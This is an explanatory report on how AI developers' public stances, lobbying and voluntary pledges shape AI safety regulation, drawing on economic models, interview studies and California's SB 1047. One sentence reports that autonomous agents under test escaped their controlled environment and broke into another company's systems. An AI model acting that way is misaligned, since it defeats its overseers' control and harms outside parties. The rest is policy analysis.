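# How AI Developers' Public Positions Affect the Strictness of AI Safety Regulation

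## What developers promise, what regulators require, and how to trace the link

AI safety regulation is the set of laws and agency rules that require companies to check their AI systems for dangerous abilities and limit the harm those systems can do. It applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. US state laws usually define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Between 2023 and the end of 2026, California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and the US federal government wrote or debated such rules. The companies endorsed some bills, fought others, drafted their own, and published promises about their own conduct. It is hard to determine whether any of this made the resulting rules stricter or looser, because companies and lawmakers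 respond to each other and to the same events.

### Stances and commitments

A stance is what a developer says in public about a particular rule or about regulation in general. A July 2025 comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that their stances varied widely. Elon Musk of xAI supported SB 1047, a California safety bill of 2024, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic gave conditional support, first raising objections and later writing that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Developers can also take a stance by proposing an alternative, as Google, Meta and OpenAI did in 2025 when they asked for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Some companies let others speak for them, as Meta did when trade groups with ties to it opposed New York's RAISE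 Act.

A voluntary commitment is a promise about a company's own conduct that no law requires. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House to set up internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). That wording implies that no court will enforce it. Another common form of voluntary commitment is the safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

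A company's commitment can be checked against its later conduct, but its stance on regulation has to be checked against what its lobbyists ask for in private, and there is little record of that. Wei, Ezell and colleagues noted in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Some of the experts they interviewed also worried that commitments such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, set the agenda for regulation by giving lawmakers a ready-made standard.

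### From first draft to law

A US state law starts when a legislator, called the sponsor, introduces a bill. Committees in each chamber hold hearings and amend the text, both chambers must pass the same version, and the governor then signs or vetoes it. Congress works in much the same way, with the president in the governor's place. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend it until they agree.

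Legislatures publish the successive versions of a bill, so a reader can often see in which week a sentence was removed. Amendments don't show concessions made before the first version. One European policy expert told Wei and colleagues that this earlier stage may be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like, and that powerful companies may have more influence over it. The last stage can matter as much. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) reports that the RAISE Act still awaited the governor's signature and still contained a ban on releasing "high-risk models". Companies know that a governor can bargain over a bill's text before signing it.

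### The six parts of stringency

Stringency is how much a rule demands. It has six parts, and a bill can become stricter on one while becoming looser on another. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from any single law.

| Part | A strict version | A lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule covers | Every company that trains a model above the computation threshold | Only companies above the threshold that also have very large revenues |
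| What they must do | Test each model for dangerous capabilities and fix what the tests find before release | Publish a description of the company's own testing policy |
| Who checks | An outside auditor or a government evaluator with access to the model | The company certifies its own compliance |
| Whether anyone can block a release | A regulator can forbid the release until it is satisfied | The state can act only after harm has occurred |
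| Penalties | Fines that grow with the company's revenue, plus liability to victims | A small fixed fine |
| Start date | Three months after signature | Two years after signature, with room for further delay |

Scope is the part that outsiders most easily overlook. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the computation threshold and by broadly exempting open-source models, which anyone can download. Either change would keep the same duties but apply them to fewer companies. No formula combines the six parts into a single score. If a bill gains an audit requirement and loses its blocking power, an account of its strictness should include both changes, and people who fear different things will disagree about whether the bill got stronger.

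### How companies reach lawmakers

Lobbying is the best-documented channel. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the activity. The count is a poor measure of lobbying on safety rules because it includes work on data centers and self-driving vehicles, and most of the activity came from outside the traditional technology sector.

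The developers' own lobbying spending has climbed from almost nothing. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). For the same quarter of 2026 it reported $2.11 million, compared with $2.15 million for Nvidia and $1.53 million for OpenAI, though Nvidia uses a different accounting method, according to Infobae. The topics Anthropic listed ranged from children's online safety to export controls and the electricity costs of data centers. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that spending does not show that any decision changed, and that a topic on a disclosure form does not show which side the company took. The same caution applies in Brussels, where the technology industry as a whole spent €151 million on lobbying in 2025,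 according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

The AI industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it gives nothing directly to candidates. Lau and colleagues reported that by November 2025 it had raised more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Brockman's donation is not formally a position of OpenAI's, which is one reason a company's stance can be hard to determine.

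Other channels of influence leave less evidence. Companies hire former officials. Microsoft hired a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Cédric O, a former French official, lobbied over the AI Act for the French developer Mistral. Companies also fund academic research and sponsor media events, and by April 2026 OpenAI had bought a technology talk show.

To find out which channels matter most, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, and a few were in the EU and Britain. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee looked at a list of possible channels, added any that were missing, and named the ones they thought mattered most in current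 AI policy. The table lists nine of the channels and the number of interviews in which each came up.

| Channel | What the company does | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frames which problems and which solutions lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meets lawmakers and their staff, at dinners as well as in offices | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funds or favors researchers whose work then reaches lawmakers | 10 |
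| Information management | Withholds or selects facts about its systems | 9 |
| Status | Trades on technical prestige or the fame of its executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Pays for or shapes coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money, or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays the work of official bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sends more material than officials can assess | 1 |

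As examples of agenda-setting, interviewees mentioned the argument that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and the habit of reducing political questions to engineering details, which the company knows better than anyone else involved. One interviewee thought the appearance of industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, and trade associations are well placed to create that appearance.

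The counts show how many experts named each channel after seeing it on a list. They don't measure how much any channel changed a law, and in early 2024 no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing a law on general-purpose AI. The counts are also out of date. Only four interviews singled out donations, but the interviews took place a year before Leading the Future existed.

The interviews concerned regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Most interviewees did not think US policy had been captured. The concerns they did have were mainly about weak or absent rules, rather than the heavy rules that established firms seek in the classic economic theory to keep newcomers out. They disagreed about why a company would ever support regulation. One thought the motive could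 be sincere concern about public safety. Another suspected that large companies want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to catch up while they spend nothing more themselves.

### Who supplies the evidence

Most of this influence happens out of public view, but public comments are an exception. When a US federal agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final text. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered the comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. They started with 13,698 comments, removed short ones, duplicates and attachments, and kept 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each commenter cited.

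Businesses were the largest group in the data, at 709, but in comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work. A few organizations of several kinds made most of the self-citations. The top 5% of commenters, 38 in all, produced 55% of them, and these 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of one-sided information comes from a small set of organizations that keep introducing their own evidence, not from industry as a whole.

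That finding partly corrects the view that companies overwhelm regulators with technical papers. But the study counts trade associations separately from businesses, although they typically speak for companies, and they cite legal and government sources far more often than businesses do. Counting them as industry would narrow the gap. The filter for short comments also removed more than 8,000 submissions from individuals, so the remaining sample is weak evidence about ordinary citizens. Who takes part depends heavily on how a government asks. In Australia, one of three countries in *Lost in Translation* (2025), individuals made up 36% of those who answered a call for comment on AI, and firms made up 24%.

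Most importantly, citations do not show whether a comment changed a rule. Tran and colleagues could not test this, since many of the proposals have not yet led to rules. Research on other fields is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies that can meet with officials may also see little need for citations.

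### Why cause is hard to show

If a developer endorses a bill in June and the legislature passes it in September, the timing alone doesn't show whether the endorsement helped. The endorsement may have won over a few hesitant members. It is just as possible that the company saw the bill was going to pass and wanted to be on the winning side, with some goodwill it could use to influence the details.

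Outside events also make the link harder to trace, because they influence developers and legislators at the same time. In July 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations for advanced models, Infobae reported. A legislator who tightened a bill that summer could have been reacting to the lobbying or to the break-in. Sometimes the government acts first, as when rules on the release of new models became a main subject of lobbying after federal officials halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

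Elections and public opinion work in a similar way. A company that expects a new majority may soften its position before any bill has advanced. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people broadly agreed that AI requires regulation, whatever their political ideology. This gives politicians of any party an electoral reason to regulate AI and companies a commercial reason to sound supportive.

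Even a perfect match between a company's wishes and the final text proves little by itself, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued about capture in general. Catalogs of tactics do not supply the missing proof of influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency, but note that their study does not measure how far capture occurs. News reports can document a tactic but can seldom establish what the law would have looked like without it.

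Tracing a developer's influence on a particular law therefore means working through four questions:

1. What was the text before? This calls for a dated version of the bill, since press summaries often blur one draft with the next.
2. What did each developer say, and when? Companies have to be taken one at a time. On SB 1047 alone they held at least three different positions.
3. What changed? The six parts of stringency show where to look, including the duller ones such as thresholds and start dates.
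4. What else could explain the change? The candidates include incidents, elections, a governor's own views, pressure from other industries and pressure from safety advocates.

The answers will rarely settle whether a developer influenced a law, but some combinations are much stronger evidence than others. If a developer asks for a specific deletion in a dated letter and legislators make it within weeks, that is good evidence of influence, and it is stronger if nobody else had asked for the change. An endorsement that arrives after the last amendment cannot have shaped the wording, though it may still help a governor decide to sign.

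## How a company's stance can loosen or tighten the law

Economists and political scientists have identified several ways a company's position can affect a law. They worked out most of these mechanisms for pollution and consumer goods, well before any legislature wrote rules for AI. Some weaken the law and others make it stricter, and the same promise by a company can do either, depending on which law is under discussion.

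### Forestalling a stricter law

A company can restrain itself just enough that demand for a stricter law fades. Economists usually call this preemption, but "forestalling" is clearer because it avoids confusion with federal preemption. For example, JUUL, which makes nicotine vaping devices, restricted store sales of sweet and fruity flavors. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, interprets this as an attempt to head off a ban on all flavored products or on all store sales.

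Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned the idea into a formal model. They treat politics as something like a market that the public must make an effort to enter, because people who want a law have to inform themselves, organize and campaign. If firms regulate themselves first, the public may decide that the remaining gain from a law isn't worth that effort.

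Suppose, for example, that a strict law is worth 12 to the public and costs firms 10. Campaigning for it costs the public 4 and is sure to succeed.

1. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up 8 better off (12 minus 4). Firms pay 10.
2. Firms foresee this and adopt voluntary measures that are worth 8 to the public.
3. The public now has 8 without campaigning. A campaign would also leave it with 8, so it has no reason to start one.
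4. Firms come out ahead if the voluntary measures cost them less than 10.

To prevent a campaign for the law, firms must generally offer voluntary measures worth at least the value of the law minus the cost of campaigning. Suppose the law is worth 12. If campaigning costs 1, firms must offer measures worth at least 11. If it costs more than 12, they need not offer anything, because nobody will campaign.

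An established firm usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry unprofitable, for instance by building more factories than it needs. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms instead deter the public from campaigning by making it better off. If the voluntary measures cost firms 6, the public gets the same 8 it would have had after a campaign, and firms save 4. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included. But this compares self-regulation with a law that the public has to campaign for at its own expense. If the legislature had passed the law unprompted, the public would have received 12.

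Real campaigns often fail, so firms can forestall them with less voluntary safety. If a campaign has an even chance of success, firms need to offer safety worth only 4 to the public. A campaign would then raise the public's benefit from 4 to 12 half of the time, an average gain of 4, which only just covers the campaign's cost. Anything that reduces a bill's chances therefore reduces how much safety firms have to volunteer. Lobbying and election spending can do this, so a company may use them as a partial substitute for voluntary commitments.

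Forestalling also requires firms to act together. If five firms each supply measures worth 1.6 to the public, the total is 8 and the public stays out of politics. If one refuses, the total falls to 6.4, and the public again does better by campaigning, which would leave it with 8. Suppose each firm's share of the voluntary measures costs 1.2 and its share of the law would cost 2. A firm that refuses saves 1.2 if no law follows and loses 0.8 if one does. It might also expect the other four to fill the gap by supplying 2 each, which would cost each of them 1.5, still less than the law. Joint pledges reduce this temptation by making a refusal visible. The White House pledge of September 2026, which leading developers signed while mandatory bills stalled, may be an example of a whole industry forestalling regulation.

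*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) extends the analysis over time and adds activists who can boycott a firm. When no regulator is active, firms in this model regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts firms. When a regulator is active, they do so to avoid public regulation, which benefits firms at the activists' expense. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also delays public regulation. In an earlier version of the paper, activists respond by starting and continuing boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

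A voluntary commitment may loosen AI law in practice by delaying when anyone has to comply, even if the text of the bill does not change.

### Do voluntary measures reduce demand for law?

Maxwell and colleagues tested half of their theory, that firms clean up when they feel threatened by regulation, using data on toxic chemical releases in the United States. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, reasoning that organized environmentalists can campaign more easily. Where membership rose, firms reduced their toxic releases. This supports the claim, although people who join conservation groups may also put pressure on firms as customers, employees or neighbors. The test does not show whether the cleanup then led to weaker laws.

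Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action by companies changes support for strict rules. They ran experiments on six environmental issues with voters, government officials and environmental activists, and the conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Participants first said how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then read about a voluntary program by companies and rated their support for the strict rule again.

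The programs committed companies to containers with either 70% or 30% recycled content, and they included either every company in the industry or only half. Relatively modest programs reduced all three groups' support for the stricter rule, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry took part.

To illustrate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated how often supporters of regulation would defeat opponents. Malhotra reports the results in a plain-language summary.

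| Voluntary program | Simulated cases in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies, 30% recycled content | 16% |
| All companies, 70% recycled content | 4% |

Programs that included only half of the companies lowered the figure only slightly. When every company joined, a weak program lowered it by 52 percentage points, and a strong one with more than twice the recycled content lowered it by 64. Most of the effect therefore came from getting everyone to join. A company that cares only about avoiding regulation would spend its effort on recruiting competitors to a modest pledge. Malhotra concludes that greenwashing, meaning environmental claims with little substance, may work if a whole industry does it. He sees this as a reason for outside bodies to audit what companies do and tell the public.

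The percentages come from a simulation based on survey answers, so they don't show that 52 in every 100 bills would fail. Participants also answered soon after reading a description of a program, without hearing an opposing campaign argue that the program was inadequate, as supporters of a bill would immediately do in a real debate.

A second set of experiments found the opposite effect. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies of politically contested corporate practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They hypothesized that people might lose interest in a law because companies were already handling the problem, or that the companies' action might alert people to a problem that called for a law. The results favored the second hypothesis. Announcing a change in corporate practice could increase support for legislation,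 though the effect depended on the listener's political orientation. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they explain a proposal to the public.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what companies had volunteered, such as a packaging ban after a pledge to use recycled plastic. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require a practice companies had already adopted. A voluntary practice may therefore make it easier to pass a law that requires it and harder to pass one that goes further.

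If the same is true of AI, published safety frameworks would help a bill that requires developers to publish them and hurt a bill that lets a regulator block a release. The same voluntary commitment would then raise the minimum the law requires and lower the maximum it is likely to reach. Neither group of researchers tested this on AI, so it remains a hypothesis, but it is a reason to check whether each bill codifies what companies already do or adds something new.

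### Raising rivals' costs, and the wider argument about capture

A company may also support a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself. The simplest case is a rule with a fixed cost. Suppose every developer must pay $5 million a year for an independent audit. If two companies each have a 10% profit margin before the audit, it would take 0.1% of the profit of the one with $50 billion in revenue and 10% of the profit of the one with $500 million. The large company loses money on the audit but may gain more if smaller competitors raise their prices, slow down or leave the market.

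The usual reply to the charge that such laws protect large developers from start-ups is that a law can apply its most expensive duties only to companies above a certain revenue, as recent state laws do. This largely answers the charge, because small firms then pay nothing for those duties, but it works less well for medium-sized companies. With a threshold of $500 million, a company with $2 billion in revenue would pay 0.25% of it for a $5 million audit, while a company with $50 billion would pay 0.01%. A growing company may also worry about the threshold before reaching it.

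A company also gains an advantage over equally large competitors when the law requires what that company already does, as one of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected. Some firms may create this advantage deliberately. Dana and Nadler cite earlier theoretical work by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò, in which a firm adopts stricter and more expensive measures than the law requires in order to trigger tougher regulation that hurts its rivals. The firm's motive is selfish, but the resulting law may still be good if it reduces a serious danger.

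The suspicion that companies back regulation for selfish reasons is part of the argument about regulatory capture, which starts from unequal stakes. Suppose a safety law costs five companies $100 million each and gives each of 300 million people a benefit worth $2. The law is worth having, because its benefits total $600 million and its costs $500 million. But few people will campaign for $2, while each company has reason to spend many millions on stopping the law. Officials also come to depend on companies for knowledge about their products. Over time, rules shift toward what the industry wants. Established firms can obtain a rule that keeps newcomers out for similar reasons, since customers who pay slightly higher prices as a result have little reason to organize.

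The argument that AI companies support regulation to raise their rivals' costs is useful only when it predicts which details a company will favor. Without such predictions, self-interest can explain any position, since a company that opposes a bill can be accused of trying to escape regulation and one that supports it of trying to crush its competitors. A company that wants to raise rivals' costs should prefer duties with high fixed costs, few exemptions for smaller firms, and a legal standard that matches its own current practice. If it accepts a generous exemption for small companies, or asks for duties that it doesn't yet meet itself, the explanation becomes less plausible.

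### Showing that a rule is feasible

Legislators and regulators often hesitate because they can't tell how much harm a rule would do. They may worry that a testing requirement will stop useful products from reaching the market, and companies have an incentive to encourage that worry. A developer that runs the tests voluntarily provides evidence to the contrary.

Suppose a legislator thinks a testing requirement would bring the public 12 units of benefit. It would do 2 units of harm if companies can run the tests easily and 20 if the tests halt useful products. The legislator puts the chance of the worse outcome at 60%, which makes the expected harm 12.8 (60% of 20 plus 40% of 2), so the legislator leaves the requirement out. Then one developer runs the tests for a year, publishes the results and releases its products on time. The legislator lowers the chance of the worse outcome to 10%, the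 expected harm falls to 3.8, and the legislator puts the requirement back in. The decision changed because the legislator is less afraid of making a harmful mistake, while the expected benefit stayed the same.

A developer's public statements can help tighten or loosen a law. When an industry association says that nobody could comply with a bill, a single large developer weakens that claim by saying it could. But officials who trust a developer's technical judgment may drop a clause that the developer calls unworkable.

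Companies have reason to be careful about what they volunteer. Dana and Nadler cite research by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, two of the economists behind the forestalling model, on regulators who have discretion over enforcement. Strong self-regulation can crowd out legislation, but regulators may also respond by demanding more from the firms that appear greenest. A developer that expects this may keep its best safety practices quiet or describe them as experiments. If it commits publicly, it risks a legislature making the commitment permanent.

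A requirement that one company can meet may not be feasible for all. A test that needs a large staff and privileged access to a model's internals may be routine for the largest developers but impossible for others. If legislators consider only the largest developers' costs, a rule that seems cheap will unintentionally raise costs for their rivals.

### Law as protection from being undercut

A company can want stricter law for another selfish reason. It may be willing to spend more on safety if others do the same, but have no way to make sure they will. An enforceable law solves this problem. Game theorists have modeled this situation both between business partners and between competitors.

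*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes two hypothetical companies that agree in advance how to divide the revenue from an AI product. The creator builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety. The adapter turns it into a product for a particular use, such as medicine, and can add safety but not remove it. In the simplest version of the analysis, revenue rises in proportion to the final product's safety, while the cost of safety work rises with the square of the safety level, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Before work begins, the regulator can set a minimum safety level for the creator, the adapter or both. Penalties are strict enough that the companies either comply or abandon the product.

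Let C stand for the safety level that the creator reaches and S for the safety of the final product. If the two companies split revenue equally and every other parameter is 1, as in the paper's examples, their profits are:

- Creator: ½S − C²
- Adapter: ½S − (S − C)²

Without regulation, each company does safety work until another unit costs more than its half of the extra revenue, so each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. The table shows the formulas' results for this case and three others.

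| Situation | Creator's level (C) | Final safety (S) | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the adapter only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Private agreement on 0.5 and 1, which the adapter breaks | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Legal minimums of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

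The weak rule makes the product less safe than no rule. Once the law forces the adapter to reach 0.4, the creator can skip safety work and leave it all to the adapter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, some weak rule of this kind makes the product less safe however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Legal minimums for both companies double the safety of the product and raise both profits. A voluntary agreement on the same levels would fail, because once the creator has done its part, the adapter earns more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1. The creator would then earn less than it would have with no agreement, and since it can foresee this, it never makes the investment. A law lets each company rely on the other to meet its level. Laufer and colleagues infer that rational developers might seek regulation, and they suggest this as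 a possible reason some companies publicly call for it.

They also simulated 49,686 games in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety. The harmful rules were again weak ones that applied mostly to the adapter and set a minimum just below the level companies would have reached anyway. The rules that benefited both companies placed roughly equal demands on each.

This bears on the common position that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying models. In the economic model, a developer gains from a weak rule on its customers even though the product gets worse. A developer that also asks for binding rules on itself has a better claim to be seeking mutual commitment. However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that safer products earn more. Safety that customers don't notice, such as protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly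 harm other people, brings in little revenue, so companies would have less to gain from a law that requires it.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models competition as a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, each developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Skipping them makes a developer faster by a factor s, but a developer that wins this way has some probability of losing everything in a disaster.

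Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster. The prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. Measured as a share of the prize over the time that a careful developer needs to win it, the payoffs are as follows:

- If both are careful, each gets 0.5.
- If one skips precautions and the other is careful, the first wins the race and gets 0.6 on average (1.5 times the 40% chance of avoiding disaster). The careful one gets almost nothing.
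- If both skip precautions, each gets 0.3.

Each developer earns more by skipping precautions, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.3 when they could have had 0.5. With this speed advantage, private and joint interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. For any speed advantage s, the limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Above that range, developers tend toward caution without any rule. Below it, they earn more when both skip precautions than when both take them.

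Han and colleagues then compared two remedies in a simulated population of 100 developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. One slows down every developer that skips precautions, as punishment. The other lets pairs of developers commit to safety in advance and punishes only those who commit and then cheat. Developers who refuse to commit can take risks without punishment. But in the main version of the model, developers who are willing to commit take precautions only if their opponent has committed too, so a risk-taker can't count on racing against a careful opponent.

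In the model, punishing everyone suppressed risk-taking even at low levels of danger, where it is beneficial. Voluntary commitments avoided this. They also produced more safety than punishment alone in much of the range where private and joint interests conflict, particularly when punishing others set the punisher back heavily. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. But when punishment was inefficient, some players signed commitments and ignored them.

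The commitments in the paper's model carry penalties, so they are closer to contracts than to the usual corporate pledge, although readers could take the title to mean that voluntary promises are enough. A developer that wants protection from being undercut should therefore ask for audits and penalties that apply to itself as well as its competitors, while one that wants to prevent a law should prefer a promise that nobody can enforce.

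The model also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. In a disaster, the risk-taker loses its prize and nobody else is harmed. The claim that some unsafe development is beneficial depends heavily on this assumption. With a 20% risk and the same speed advantage, two developers who skip precautions together earn 1.2 times as much as two careful ones. If a disaster also did harm to outsiders equal in value to the whole prize, the total would fall to 0.9 times, and caution would be the better choice. For technology whose worst failures might harm millions of people, the range in which skipping precautions benefits society would be much smaller than in the model.

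### Safety language as an argument against oversight

Some critics think the concept of AI safety can itself weaken regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines the use of safety language against oversight. Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, observes in *AI Safety* (2024) that enthusiasm for AI safety comes mainly from governments and corporations, unlike enthusiasm for other research on using AI for social good. He finds a tension between safety and ideals such as transparency. He also worries that the safety label makes exploitative AI look respectable, and that the debate has already influenced some regulation in undesirable ways.

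The worked example of forestalling assumes that everyone agrees on what a voluntary measure is worth. In practice, companies help define the problem that the measure is supposed to solve. If the public comes to believe that developers make AI safe by testing their own models, a testing program will seem to provide most of what a law could. People will then overlook harms that such tests don't cover, such as discrimination or poor working conditions, and companies can satisfy them by doing less.

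The argument that companies use safety language to avoid oversight is weaker as a general account of what they are doing, because the same language appears in demands for audits, government testing and powers to stop a release, all of which increase oversight. Whether a company is using it to avoid oversight depends on what else the company proposes. A testing program supports the critics if the company offers it in place of a bill, but points toward codification if the company also asks for the law to require it.

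### From plastic packaging to frontier AI

Frontier AI has few leading developers, which should make forestalling regulation easier than in most industries. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that participation by the whole industry matters most, and a handful of companies can quickly sign a joint pledge. With so few companies, though, the public can see that the industry is divided when one prominent developer refuses to sign or endorses a strict bill. Companies that release open models or work in other countries may also remain outside any pledge.

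Pledges are harder to check in AI than in packaging. Anyone with a laboratory can measure the recycled content of a bottle, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer tested a model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. This makes empty pledges more tempting and independent audits more valuable. One visible failure can also destroy a pledge's credibility, because the public has little else to judge it by.

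Demand for regulation can also change much faster in AI, so a pledge that satisfies the public may look inadequate within months. In the first example, if an accident raises the value people place on the strict law from 12 to 20, firms must offer measures worth 16 instead of 8.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 14,239 adults published in July 2026, gives some idea of what regulation the public would accept. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg showed participants in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate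 how much each one affected people's choices.

Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. They also preferred rules developed by governments to rules developed by firms, but that gap was about a quarter as large. Participants in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government rules, Brazilians slightly preferred rules from technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People wanted governments to make the rules for AI in policing and warfare, but had no preference about who made them for AI in the workplace.

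When people care strongly about safety but only weakly about who writes the rules, companies have room to forestall regulation. Many people might accept a credible industry program if it appeared to protect them, but the argument that regulation slows innovation might be less persuasive. Companies that oppose a bill would then do better to offer their own safety program than to talk about economic growth.

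People who saw AI as risky and unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, preferred safety by a wider margin. An incident that leads more people to hold these views could therefore strengthen demand for strict rules, whatever companies have promised. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation, which is evidence against the idea that a company can reduce public demand for a law by appearing trustworthy.

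The survey is still only indirect evidence about forestalling, because Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should develop the rules and did not test whether hearing about a voluntary commitment changes people's minds. Their three subjects also did not include testing frontier models before release, where the danger is less familiar than in policing or the workplace. An experiment in the style of Malhotra and colleagues would be more direct. It would measure participants' support for two AI bills before and after they read about an industry pledge. One bill would require companies' existing safety practices, and the other would allow a regulator to block a release.

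## California's SB 1047: conditional support, opposition and a veto

SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024 with the backing of three advocacy groups. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Legislators rewrote much of the text two weeks before the final votes. Anthropic had by then sent them an itemized list of requests, which can be compared with the changes they made.

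### What the bill would have required

The July 3 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was the last before the rewrite. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

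The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. The definition also covered other harms of similar gravity.

Developers had duties at each stage:

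1. Before training, they had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. This was a safety framework with legal force, and it had to name specific tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
2. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
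3. Every year, they had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 they also had to hire an outside auditor. They had 72 hours to report any safety incident.

Operators of large computing clusters would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance and review the certifications. The attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

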